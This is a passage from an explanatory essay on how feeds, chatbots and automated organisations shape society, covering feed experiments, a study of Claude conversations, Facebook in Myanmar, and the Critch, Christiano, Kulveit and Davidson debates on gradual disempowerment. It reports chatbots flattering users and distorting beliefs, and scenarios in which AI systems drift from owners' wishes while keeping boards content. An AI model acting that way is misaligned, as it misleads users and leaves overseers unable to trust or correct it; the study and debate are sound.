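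That comparison describes only the size of the change. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so it could not show how long the change lasted. The statistical margins were also wide, and the warming could have been anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. People felt less angry and sad while they scrolled through the calmer feed, but that difference had gone by the final survey. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the calmer feed did not significantly affect how much they used it. A platform might therefore be able to reduce hostility without losing much engagement, though an experiment of this size could have missed a small loss.

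### What experiments on individuals can miss

All of these experiments compare people who live in the same society. Suppose engagement ranking leads newspapers to write angrier headlines. People with ranked and chronological feeds will both read those headlines, so an experiment will find no difference between the groups even if the whole country has become angrier. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020, about 10,000 for every participant in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment. Changing so few feeds gave writers no reason to change what they wrote.

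Narayanan makes the same point about platforms' own tests, which assume that each user's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. He argues that feeds also weaken institutions such as journalism and science by rewarding work for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Comparing individual users would not reveal this effect. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because the people posting have learned what spreads and the algorithm may have suggested the accounts that appear in it.

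The experiments provide good evidence that feeds change what people see, and some evidence that this shifts opinions a little. The effect on a whole country could be much larger or close to zero. Researchers can't reliably estimate it by multiplying a seven-week effect by the number of years people have used social media, because opinions may stop changing after the first few months or drift back, and friends and television also influence people in other ways. An experiment that changed the feed for entire towns would reveal more, but it would need the platforms' cooperation, or laws like the EU's that give outside researchers access to data.

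### When chatbots give similar answers

More than a billion people now use AI chatbots. A chatbot writes its own answers instead of ranking other people's posts, so thousands of people who ask the same question may read much the same reply.

Switching to another company's chatbot may not change the reply much. Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), gave language models requests that have no single right answer. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Ross and colleagues found a similar overlap in language models' trading decisions. Shared metaphors are harmless, and models should agree on well-established facts. The risk is greater for questions on which informed people disagree, because one way of framing the issue could crowd out the others. If so, chatbots from several companies would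 influence public opinion as if they were a single source.

Chatbots can also affect the opinions of people who use them only for help with writing. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 2,582 people wrote about contested social issues. Some had an assistant whose suggestions for continuing their sentences consistently favoured one side. Their views moved towards that side, and most did not notice the bias. Warning people about it did not prevent the shift. The researchers had biased the assistant on purpose, so the experiments show that this kind of influence is possible, but they do not measure how strongly ordinary assistants influence opinions or in which direction.

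### What happens in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic. The paper calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In discussions of AI risk, disempowerment usually means losing influence over institutions.

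Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them to rank the economy above nature. It might also draft a public comment that does not express what they think. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for such distortion, which a Claude model rated as none, mild, moderate or severe.

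Severe potential to distort beliefs, such as by confirming a delusion or making up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer. The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with about 5% of those about society and culture and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations.

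The researchers found signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, for example when users acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. In 0.018%, they found signs of distorted actions, such as users sending messages that Claude had drafted and later regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to the conversation to say so. The ratings are also imprecise. Over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but one level can be the difference between moderate and severe.

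Even rare problems affect many people when a chatbot is widely used. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs. But the data cover one company's product over one week, and people may use other chatbots differently.

When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing too readily with what they already believed, not by inventing falsehoods, and users often sought this agreement. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Developers commonly use human ratings to train chatbots, so a feedback loop like the one in social media feeds could develop, in which people reward answers that do not serve them well. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became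 more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but a change in who submits ratings may be one reason.

A chatbot that flatters draws each user further into their own beliefs, so its errors differ from user to user and may leave people with fewer facts in common. Chatbots that all give the same answer could instead spread one mistake to everybody. Nobody has yet measured how strong either effect is across a whole country.

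### Facebook and the Rohingya

The most serious accusation against a recommendation system concerns Myanmar. In August 2017, an armed group from the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, attacked police posts. The army then began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. In 2018, a United Nations fact-finding mission called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate and said prosecutors should investigate senior generals for genocide.

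The UN fact-finding mission found that for most users in Myanmar, Facebook was the internet, that people seeking to spread hatred had found it useful, and that the company's response had been slow and ineffective. Reuters reported that in early 2015 only two people reviewing problem posts for Facebook spoke Burmese. The *New York Times* reported that military personnel had secretly run fake accounts and celebrity pages to spread propaganda. In August 2018 Facebook removed military-linked accounts and pages that had almost 12 million followers. That November, it accepted that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

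Much of this influence was directed, because the army used Facebook on purpose and soldiers carried out the attacks. The undirected part would be whatever the ranking system added by showing hateful posts to more people because those posts drew reactions.

Investigators disagree about how much Facebook contributed to the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the UN fact-finding mission, said in March 2018 that social media had played a determining role. In its report, the mission was more cautious, calling for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence. It also regretted that the company could not provide data on hate speech in Myanmar. Amnesty International concluded in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's algorithms had actively spread hatred of the Rohingya and that the company had contributed substantially to the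 abuses. Its evidence about how Facebook ranked posts came largely from internal company documents, many of which describe the company's systems in general or date from after the violence of 2017.

The best-documented version of Facebook's ranking formula, which gave heavy weight to reshares, dates from 2018, after the worst of the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Facebook was already ranking posts by predicted engagement in 2017, so amplification is plausible, but nobody has published an experiment or records that show how large it was. A chronological feed would also have carried the military's posts to the millions who followed its pages. And the military had already driven large numbers of Rohingya out of the country in 1978 and the early 1990s, long before Facebook existed.

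There is therefore strong evidence that Facebook's reach and poor moderation helped people who wanted violence in Myanmar, but much weaker evidence that its ranking system made the violence worse. To separate these effects, investigators would need Facebook's records of which hateful posts people there saw because they followed the author, and which ones the system recommended.

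## Could automated organisations stop serving people even if each AI system obeys its owner?

Facebook's managers chose to be less aggressive in ranking harmful posts lower because people were opening the app less often, but they could have chosen differently. Some researchers worry about a future in which AI systems make nearly all such choices and any manager who overrules them loses business to a rival that doesn't. Companies and governments as a whole might then gradually stop meeting people's needs, even if each system does what its owner asks.

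Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, told stories of this kind, in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or AI system is the cause. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued more generally that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. Critics of both works think that if AI systems did what their owners wanted, at least some people would stay in power.

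### Processes that continue whoever carries them out

Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic processes" for processes that tend to play out whichever agents carry out the steps. A group of people walking to a restaurant is a simple example. The process is robust because if one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is at the front chooses the way, and that person changes during the walk. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going than to persuade that friend alone.

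Zwetsloot and Dafoe described risks that stay about the same when any one agent changes its behaviour. Critch adds that if a process is this robust, some feedback is probably keeping it on course, and calls that feedback a control loop. No one has to control the loop, and Critch warns against treating these processes as agents. Some of these processes are useful. For instance, organisations with very good safety records have routines that keep working whoever is on shift.

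In one of Critch's stories, two countries each build an AI system to detect attacks, and each threatens to answer any attack with all-out destruction. In one version the systems retaliate automatically. In another, officials monitor the systems and have orders to retaliate if an attack is reported. In both versions a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. Involving people in the decision doesn't help much here, because the danger comes from a policy of deterring threats with threats. Critch accepts that one could also call this war an accident, and that a more reliable detector would make it less likely.

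### The production web

Critch's main story begins with software that studies a company's accounts, working methods and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, even settling disputes between staff. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, form a network called the "production web", trading more and more with one another and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. One company in the web develops software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most companies in the web have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

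At first the public benefits, because goods are cheap and plentiful. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the records they would need to see what the companies are doing. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The companies are hard to take to court, because competition cases depend mainly on whether consumers are getting a good deal. By the time people agree that the companies are acting against humanity's long-term interests, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

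Critch tells the story four times with different details.

| Version | Where automation starts | What banks or governments do |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Companies stop using banks, and regulators lose track of them. |
| 1b | Software engineering | The same as in 1a. |
| 1c | Management | Banks automate too. Regulators demand reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster, and stricter ones relax their rules or lose importance. |
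| 1d | Deal-making by software organisations that run themselves | Governments respond slowly because the organisations seem to be helping. Most of the story takes place within about a year. |

All four versions end in extinction because competition acts as the control loop in each of them. Suppose a company in the web decides that a human manager must approve every contract. Its deals now take days instead of seconds, so customers and then investors leave, and faster companies take over its share of production. The economy is soon about as automated as it would have been without the company's decision. Critch therefore thinks one can predict more automation without knowing which jobs will be automated first.

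Competition explains why the companies automate, but not why they would stop benefiting people. That part of the story depends on the assumption that the companies' objective is loosely to maximise production, but their "true" objectives are opaque networks of parameters, which training in the early years shaped to reward productive business practices. Most of the later dispute is about that assumption.

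### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies and governments serve people at all. They make six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and states, serve people's preferences fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they rely on people's work and thinking.
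3. If they come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. A company can use its wealth to influence the law, for example, and the new law can make it wealthier.
6. If many systems drift, especially together, people may become unable to command resources or influence events, and in the end perhaps unable to feed themselves. This would be an existential catastrophe.

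The second claim, that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, is the most important. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas were willing to work for money, and because the customer earned money by working too. Workers can strike, or refuse to join an industry they think is harmful. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' wages has a practical reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. If it lived mainly on taxes from AI companies' profits, it would have much less reason to care whether they were represented. Kulveit and colleagues think the protection people get from being needed is easy to overlook because nobody has lived without it. They acknowledge that states and economies have done terrible things to people, but those systems still needed people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

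Earlier machines didn't remove the safeguard. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly all mental work, so displaced workers would have fewer jobs to move into. Firms would also have reasons to prefer AI even where people were equally good. They can copy an AI system quickly, whereas training a person takes years, and they don't have to pay a minimum wage or social security contributions for AI. Students' expectations could also make firms rely on AI sooner, because fewer students will train as accountants if they think that AI will soon do the accounts.

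The outcome could be more or less severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today but direct a shrinking share of the economy, as more and more activity serves AI systems' own operations. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford necessities. Neither outcome requires any AI system to seek power. (The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both this scenario and a similar one leave out how strongly society would resist.)

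### What current figures show

If institutions serve people because they need people's work, the share of income that goes to workers seems worth tracking. Kulveit and colleagues describe this share as remarkably stable in the United States, at around 60% for over a century, but other statistics show a decline. Workers' share of output was 63.9% in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen about 11 percentage points to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

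A broader measure compares pay and benefits with all the income earned in the country. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that workers received 49.6% by that measure in the same quarter, and that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which they get less than half. The two measures count different things, so the three-point gap between them isn't a fall in the share.

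AI did not start this decline, which began two decades before ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech by Barr, a Federal Reserve official, who said the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. AI may have sped up the recent fall, from 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.7% in the third, but data from three quarters isn't enough to separate AI's effect from that of a profit surge with other causes.

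The labour share is also an imperfect measure of how much firms need people. American businesses pay workers a smaller share of what they produce than they did in late 2019, but total hours worked have since grown by 0.4% a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If every firm still stopped when its staff went on strike, workers would keep much of their leverage even with a labour share of 40%. The income that workers don't receive also goes to people, through their ownership of companies and other property.

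The argument is more directly about delegation, for which there is no comparable quarterly statistic. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote their paper in January 2025, they thought firms had handed over only a few decisions to algorithms, in areas such as trading, logistics and product recommendations. AI agents have since taken on much longer tasks, but an agent can spend a day writing software to order without deciding what the company should sell.

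Knowing how often people reject an AI system's proposals, and whether the firm could still manage if they rejected more of them, would be more useful than counting the firms that use AI. One firm might use AI to draft contracts with suppliers, another to recommend a supplier, and a third to choose suppliers without asking anybody, yet all three would answer "yes" in a survey asking whether they use AI. Even a rule that a person must approve each choice is weak evidence that people are in control, because a manager who approves 500 recommendations a day has probably not thought about most of them.

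Sharma and colleagues, who studied conversations with Claude, suggest one way that individual reliance on AI could become a problem for the whole economy. People who rely heavily on AI might produce work that reflects their own values less well but is faster or better in other respects. If that work outcompeted everyone else's, it would make up a growing share of the economy. The study covered only individual users, so it does not show whether this is happening inside firms.

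### Would obedient systems ruin their owners?

Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*, disputed the production web story in the comments on Critch's post. He agreed that competition would make firms automate, trade quickly and invest heavily. But he argued that a firm whose AI is aligned with its shareholders would do the same and then give them the proceeds. Because shareholders want to stay alive, an AI chief executive that served them would work as hard to secure oxygen, if it were running out, as to build factories. Christiano concluded that the story is dangerous only to the extent that its AI systems are misaligned, which would make it a failure of intent alignment rather than a separate risk.

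Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that a number very close to 1 should not be treated as 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. If each decision to hand over more work preserved 99.99% of the owners' influence, they would have about 37% of it left after 10,000 decisions. This calculation assumes that the losses accumulate and nobody repairs them, which is much of what Christiano disputes.

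Critch also argued that systems which serve their owners fairly well can interact badly. Suppose two companies fish the same waters, and each has an AI system that does exactly what its owner asks. If both limit their catch, each earns $10 million a year. If only one does, it earns $4 million and the other earns $14 million. If neither does, the fish become scarce and each earns $6 million. Each company earns more by fishing without a limit, whatever its rival does, so both end up with $6 million instead of $10 million.

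Christiano accepted that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining. But another participant asked why the AI chief executives wouldn't see the problem coming, warn their boards and negotiate a limit. In Critch's scenario, the boards have by then told them to stop checking in, because regular meetings kept each AI close to what its board wanted but slowed the company down. Each AI warns that it will make more decisions its board dislikes, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement.

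Christiano considers such a system clearly misaligned, because it keeps the board content with each decision while moving further and further from what the board really wants. Alignment research is meant to prevent this kind of behaviour. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "aligned" means. Critch counts a system as fairly well aligned if it follows its instructions and its owner is happy to keep using it, while Christiano expects an aligned system not to take advantage of its owner's inattention.

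Another part of the disagreement is about how much work it takes to check an AI system. One commenter suggested that if a small team can do it in a couple of days, a system that drifts between checks was only slightly misaligned to begin with, as Critch thinks. On this view, Christiano's description fits better if checking takes a large fraction of the effort that went into training the system.

The researcher Carl Shulman added that governments would step in. A few countries hold most of the world's economic and military power, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. Shulman thought that if these governments had honest AI advice about what was coming, they would have the motive and the means to stop it. Critch was less confident. In 2021 he put the chance of a race to the bottom that ends in extinction this century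 at 10% or more, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single AI system or group. Shulman agreed that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks, but thought that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the danger.

Shulman's argument works best for a danger that advisers can recognise and describe. In the fishing example, anyone can see the catch falling. In the production web, people get richer for most of the story, so a government that acted early would have to give up visible benefits to avoid a harm that its advisers might only be able to call likely.

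Firms also may not always serve their shareholders. A commenter pointed out that a company can raise its share price by polluting the air its shareholders breathe, or by ruining another company they also own shares in. An AI system could therefore pursue the company's official goal perfectly and still harm the shareholders.

### Power for a few people, or for nobody?

Critics of Kulveit and colleagues make a similar objection, most thoroughly in Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that they would still own shares, land and data centres. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to the owners, who wouldn't need to be clever to keep their wealth because AI systems could invest it for them. Even if AI systems did earn wages, companies could make so many copies of them that their pay would fall to roughly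 the cost of running them, and governments could tax that pay.

The result could be a very unequal world in which a few people own almost everything, but those people would not have lost power. Davidson also expects some people to keep political power. Leaders of the main AI companies and of countries such as the United States and China could ask truthful AI systems whether they were about to lose control, and these leaders are few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

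Kulveit replied below Davidson's essay that AI systems will mostly be aligned with institutions, which are themselves poorly aligned with people. On this view, the head of a large company or state often serves it more than controls it. Leaders gain money and status by doing what the institution needs, and lose their position if they stop. An AI system that serves the institution would keep doing so even if the leader had no real say.

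Kulveit's example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from medieval bodies that collected customs duties for a king who could set the duties and spend the money. It still collects taxes in the king's name, but he no longer sets them or decides how the money is spent. Owners of an automated economy might likewise receive an income on paper while having little say over where it came from or how it was used. Their property would also depend on the state's willingness to protect it. That is already true, but people who lose their savings today can usually go back to work, and in an automated economy they might not be able to.

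A commenter objected that British kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was beheaded after fighting Parliament, James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave up their remaining powers with these fates and that of Louis XVI of France in mind. If that is the right comparison, the loss of human power would involve open conflict and look more like an AI takeover than a gradual drift. The example still shows that a title can outlast its power, but it gives little reason to expect people to lose power without noticing.

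Davidson also asked what would make a government's AI systems put the state above the officials who run it, and why those officials wouldn't notice and change the systems' instructions. Kulveit sees two possibilities. If the systems serve the state in general, no person has real power over them, and officials merely approve what they propose. If they serve a particular person, such as the president, that person becomes something like a dictator, and both the state and its citizens would resist this.

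But there are options between these two. An AI system could work under rules like those for civil servants, who follow laws that elected politicians can change together but not alone. People would keep their influence if elections still decided who wrote the rules and the people writing them understood what the system was doing. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that by then AI-run companies could influence both the elections and what politicians believed.

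Davidson finds one version of gradual disempowerment coherent. In it, AI systems don't seek power but are persistently somewhat misaligned. To compete, people have to use systems that spend more than 99% of what they produce on worthless projects of their own and give the owner the rest. Many people prefer AI that flatters them to AI that tells them this is happening, and ideologies develop to justify it. Davidson doubts that AI would stay partly misaligned, because people could have millions of AI systems research better alignment. Since the process is gradual, people would also have time to learn from it and respond.

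Davidson also objects that handing decisions to AI may not be a loss. If a system understands what people want and is better than they are at achieving it, they could have more influence over their future by delegating than by deciding everything themselves. This is a fair point against treating every delegated decision as lost power. A patient who lets a surgeon operate hasn't lost control in any worrying sense. But the patient chose the surgeon and can choose another next time, and Kulveit and colleagues' concern is that people may no longer be able to choose or replace the systems that make decisions for them.

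### Firms that stay inefficient

Both the production web and gradual disempowerment assume that firms that keep people in jobs AI could do better will lose out to competitors. In practice, badly run firms often survive for a long time. The economist Robin Hanson lists examples of inefficiency in *Firm Inefficiency*, such as too many managers and the avoidance of formal methods for important decisions. His tentative explanation is that the people closest to each inefficiency benefit from it, and that political coalitions inside a firm often compete much more fiercely than firms compete with each other.

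Luck also helps inefficient firms survive. A badly run company may stay in business because it happens to own a valuable site, while a well-run one may go bankrupt because a large customer does. Where luck strongly affects results, the market removes many efficient firms.

This suggests that managers could keep their jobs and authority long after AI systems could replace them, which would give governments more time to react. It doesn't show that they could do so forever. The simulation by Willis and colleagues showed that even mild pressure to copy success can eventually change most of a population. Real firms would probably change more slowly because they have staff to protect.

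Inefficiency also weakens Christiano's side of the argument. If coalitions inside firms can keep unnecessary managers in place for decades against shareholders' interests, firms don't reliably do what shareholders want. An AI system that learned its job in such a firm might serve whichever department gave it instructions.

### How much does it cost to keep people in control?

The dispute is mainly about whether keeping people in control puts an organisation at a lasting disadvantage. If it does, organisations that keep people in control will shrink relative to those that don't, even if every AI system obeys its owner. If the disadvantage is small or occurs only once, at least some people can remain in control.

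Christiano illustrated this with savings. Suppose most investors reinvest 99% of their income, and one investor reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people. If wealth grows in proportion to the amount reinvested, this investor's wealth grows about 4% more slowly than everyone else's. After the others' wealth has grown by a factor of G, the investor keeps the following fraction of their original share:

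G^(−p)

Here p is the growth penalty, 0.04 in this case. When G is 10,000, the investor still has 69% of their original share. Christiano's estimate was about half. Growth of that size would take about 310 years at 3% a year, or 35 years at 30%. The table shows how much the remaining share depends on the penalty.

| How much more slowly the organisation grows | Fraction of its original share left after 10,000-fold growth |
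|---|---|
| 4% | 69% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 1% |

Christiano and Critch disagree partly about how much it would cost to look after people. Christiano thinks it would cost very little in a rich, automated economy. One participant in the debate over Kulveit and colleagues' paper put the cost of feeding everyone at about 1% of today's world economy. Critch accepts that the cost is small in the long run but thinks that firms which ignore human values could gain a decisive lead early on, while AI is spreading and people are still expensive.

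The answer also depends on what "keeping people in control" involves. Another participant imagined two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One spends half on a person and half on five AI workers, while its rival spends everything on ten AI workers. The rival can do far more work, which puts companies that employ people at a disadvantage. But both companies could belong to human shareholders, and paying them dividends doesn't slow the work. Competition could therefore take away most people's jobs while leaving a small number of owners in charge.

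How much human approval slows a company down depends on what its owners have to approve. If they only set broad goals once a year, they cause almost no delay. If they have to understand and approve each important decision, they may slow the company down every year. A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* compared two teams. One asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and the other asks for the same thing on condition that its people stay in charge. The defender expected the first team to win. A critic replied that the second team's AI could pursue power in exactly the same way and still let its people decide later what to do with it. The critic thought that making AI trustworthy enough for this would cause only a one-time delay. If a year's delay halved a company's market share, but the company then grew as fast as its rivals, it would keep the remaining half.

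Intent alignment partly determines how much oversight slows an organisation down. An AI system that reports honestly and explains its decisions is easier to oversee, which supports Christiano and Davidson. But if owners have to prove that a system is honest before they can rely on it, those who skip the proof will still be faster. And if Kulveit is right about institutions, a leader who insists on real oversight may lose office to one who doesn't, even when the country or company could easily maintain it.

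Nobody has measured how much human oversight of AI systems hurts a company's ability to compete. The falling labour share doesn't measure this, because a company can pay its workers less while its owners stay in charge. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing similar companies that use the same AI systems but differ in how often people can overrule them, and checking whether those with more oversight lose customers year after year.

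## Can many separate harms add up to one that cannot be undone?

Even if competition never causes humans to lose control of companies, AI could do lasting damage through many smaller harms that make one another worse. Fake videos, job losses and attacks on power grids look like separate problems, and different specialists usually work on them. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Adam Bales have made the fullest arguments that such harms could combine into an existential catastrophe.

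### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls a catastrophe accumulative if it builds up from smaller disruptions, none of which threatens humanity's future by itself. Each disruption reduces society's resilience, meaning its ability to absorb a shock and recover. Eventually a shock that people would once have survived causes a collapse they cannot reverse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage. The other type of catastrophe is decisive, meaning that a single abrupt event causes it. The standard example is an AI system far more intelligent than people that seizes factories and power stations to pursue a goal nobody intended.

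Resilience can run down. Suppose a power company keeps four spare transformers and can buy two more each year. A storm that destroys two transformers causes a short blackout, and the company can cope with one such storm every year. If two come every year, the spares run out after two years, and an identical storm can then leave a town without power for months. The accidents Perrow describes also involve several failures, but those combine within minutes or hours, whereas this kind of decline can take decades.

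Kasirzadeh expects AI's harms to build up in the economy, politics and the armed forces, and to spread between them. Some harms may also reinforce themselves. A government that responds to protests about surveillance by watching people more closely may provoke more protests. Other researchers have since adopted the distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, lists mass unemployment and "enfeeblement" among the accumulative ones.

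### The perfect storm

To illustrate the argument, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices are part of almost everything people do. Several problems have been getting worse for years:

- Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. People can't even be sure that a message from a friend is real.
- Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier germs.
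- Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens constantly, and people censor themselves.
- Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a proper basic income.
- The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, with separate technologies and rival digital currencies.

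In this scenario, a cyberattack that uses AI then hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets collapse, and riots break out. After years of faked content, people no longer trust one another or the authorities enough to restore order. Amid the disorder, AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start making more mistakes. Governments are too busy with crises at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

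Much of the influence in this story is directed. People launch the cyberattack and write the propaganda, and governments choose to spy on their citizens. But nobody is trying to cause the collapse, or plans the long decline that leaves societies unable to cope with the attack. In this story, then, undirected influence makes deliberate harm more destructive.

The size of the attack weakens the illustration. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could cause a collapse once society has become fragile, but losing power on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A smaller trigger, such as a blackout in one country, would have tested the argument better. The story shows how a collapse might happen, but Kasirzadeh doesn't say how much damage society could take before it reached the critical threshold, so readers can't use the story to judge how close the world is to a collapse.

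### Bales's three claims

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a similar argument in a form that is easier to check. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales begins with assumptions that rule out the more familiar routes to catastrophe:

- Power remains spread among many people, companies and governments.
- AI speeds up change, but people can still keep up with it, at least with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions.
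- AI agents become common, but none of them pursues its goal without limit, like the imaginary AI system that conquers the world to make paperclips.

Bales also assumes that AI quickly becomes more capable and takes on a central role in the economy, the armed forces and research. All these assumptions describe the starting point, and events could later overturn them. The argument then consists of three claims:

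1. AI will cause several distinct harms.
2. These harms will interact, so that the total is much greater than the sum of what each would have done alone.
3. The total will cause, or amount to, an existential catastrophe.

The first claim is the easiest to accept. Bales's list includes cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. Some of these harms were familiar before the present AI boom. The WannaCry cyberattack, for instance, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million.

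For the second claim, Bales gives a general reason why the harms would interact, which is that some of them reduce society's capacity to deal with all the others. Unemployment and inequality may lead to unrest, which weakens governments. Responding to one emergency after another uses up money and staff, as when Covid's peaks left Britain's health system with little spare capacity. Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so the people with the most power to solve a problem may have the least reason to do so. Disinformation makes it harder for a society to agree on what its problems are.

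These effects can also form a loop. Disinformation might weaken institutions, which could increase unemployment. Unemployment could then leave more people alienated and ready to believe disinformation. The damage depends on how much of each round carries over into the next, as with automatic selling in a market.

Bales suggests three ways a polycrisis could become an existential catastrophe. A small group of people, companies or countries could gain extreme power and keep it. People could hand over so many decisions that competing AI systems shaped the world with nobody in charge, much as in gradual disempowerment. Or an AI system that sought power could succeed because society was too weak and divided to stop it. In the first and third cases, undirected influence would have made it easier for a small group or an AI system to take control.

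Bales concludes only that all of this is plausible enough to deserve more study, not that any of it is inevitable or even more likely than not. Bales compares this to the work of NASA's engineers, who investigate how a mission might go badly wrong without having to prove that it will. For the same reason, Bales deliberately says little about interactions that reduce harm. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms too, and AI might help defenders against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers. Leaving these out is a reasonable way to look for dangers, but it cannot show how likely the dangers are, because that also depends on the helpful interactions.

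### Why safeguards fail together

The chance of losing several safeguards at once can depend heavily on whether their failures affect one another. Suppose a journalist's investigation, a regulator's order or a lawsuit could each stop a harmful product, and each has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, which is about once in a thousand years.

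Now suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a flood of convincing fake evidence. Engineers have a simple method for such cases, the beta-factor model, which the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes in a handbook for risk analysts. It splits a safeguard's chance of failure, Q, into two parts:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Here β is the share of failures that come from the common cause. The first part covers failures that affect one safeguard alone, and the second covers failures that affect all of them. All three safeguards fail if each has a separate failure in the same year, or if the common cause strikes. The chance of this is almost exactly

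[(1 − β)Q]³ + βQ

With Q = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the first term is 0.08³, or about 0.0005, and the second is 0.02. The total is about 2%, or roughly once in 50 years. A complete failure is now 20 times as likely, even though no safeguard has become less reliable.

The table shows what happens if people then try to improve matters.

| Arrangement | Chance that every safeguard fails in a year |
|---|---|
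| Three independent safeguards | 0.10% |
| Three safeguards with a fifth of failures in common | 2.05% |
| The same, plus a fourth safeguard with the same weakness | 2.00% |
| The same three, each half as likely to fail | 1.01% |
| The same three, with the common cause eliminated | 0.05% |

The fourth safeguard adds almost no protection, because the common cause disables it too. Similarly, consulting more AI models does not remove the errors they share. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that the number of safeguards matters less than what they all depend on.

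Safeguards that look different can share a weakness. Nuclear plants often have some backup pumps that run on electric motors and others that run on turbines, so losing one source of power does not stop them all. But at the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the packing that keeps a pump from leaking around its shaft failed in both kinds.

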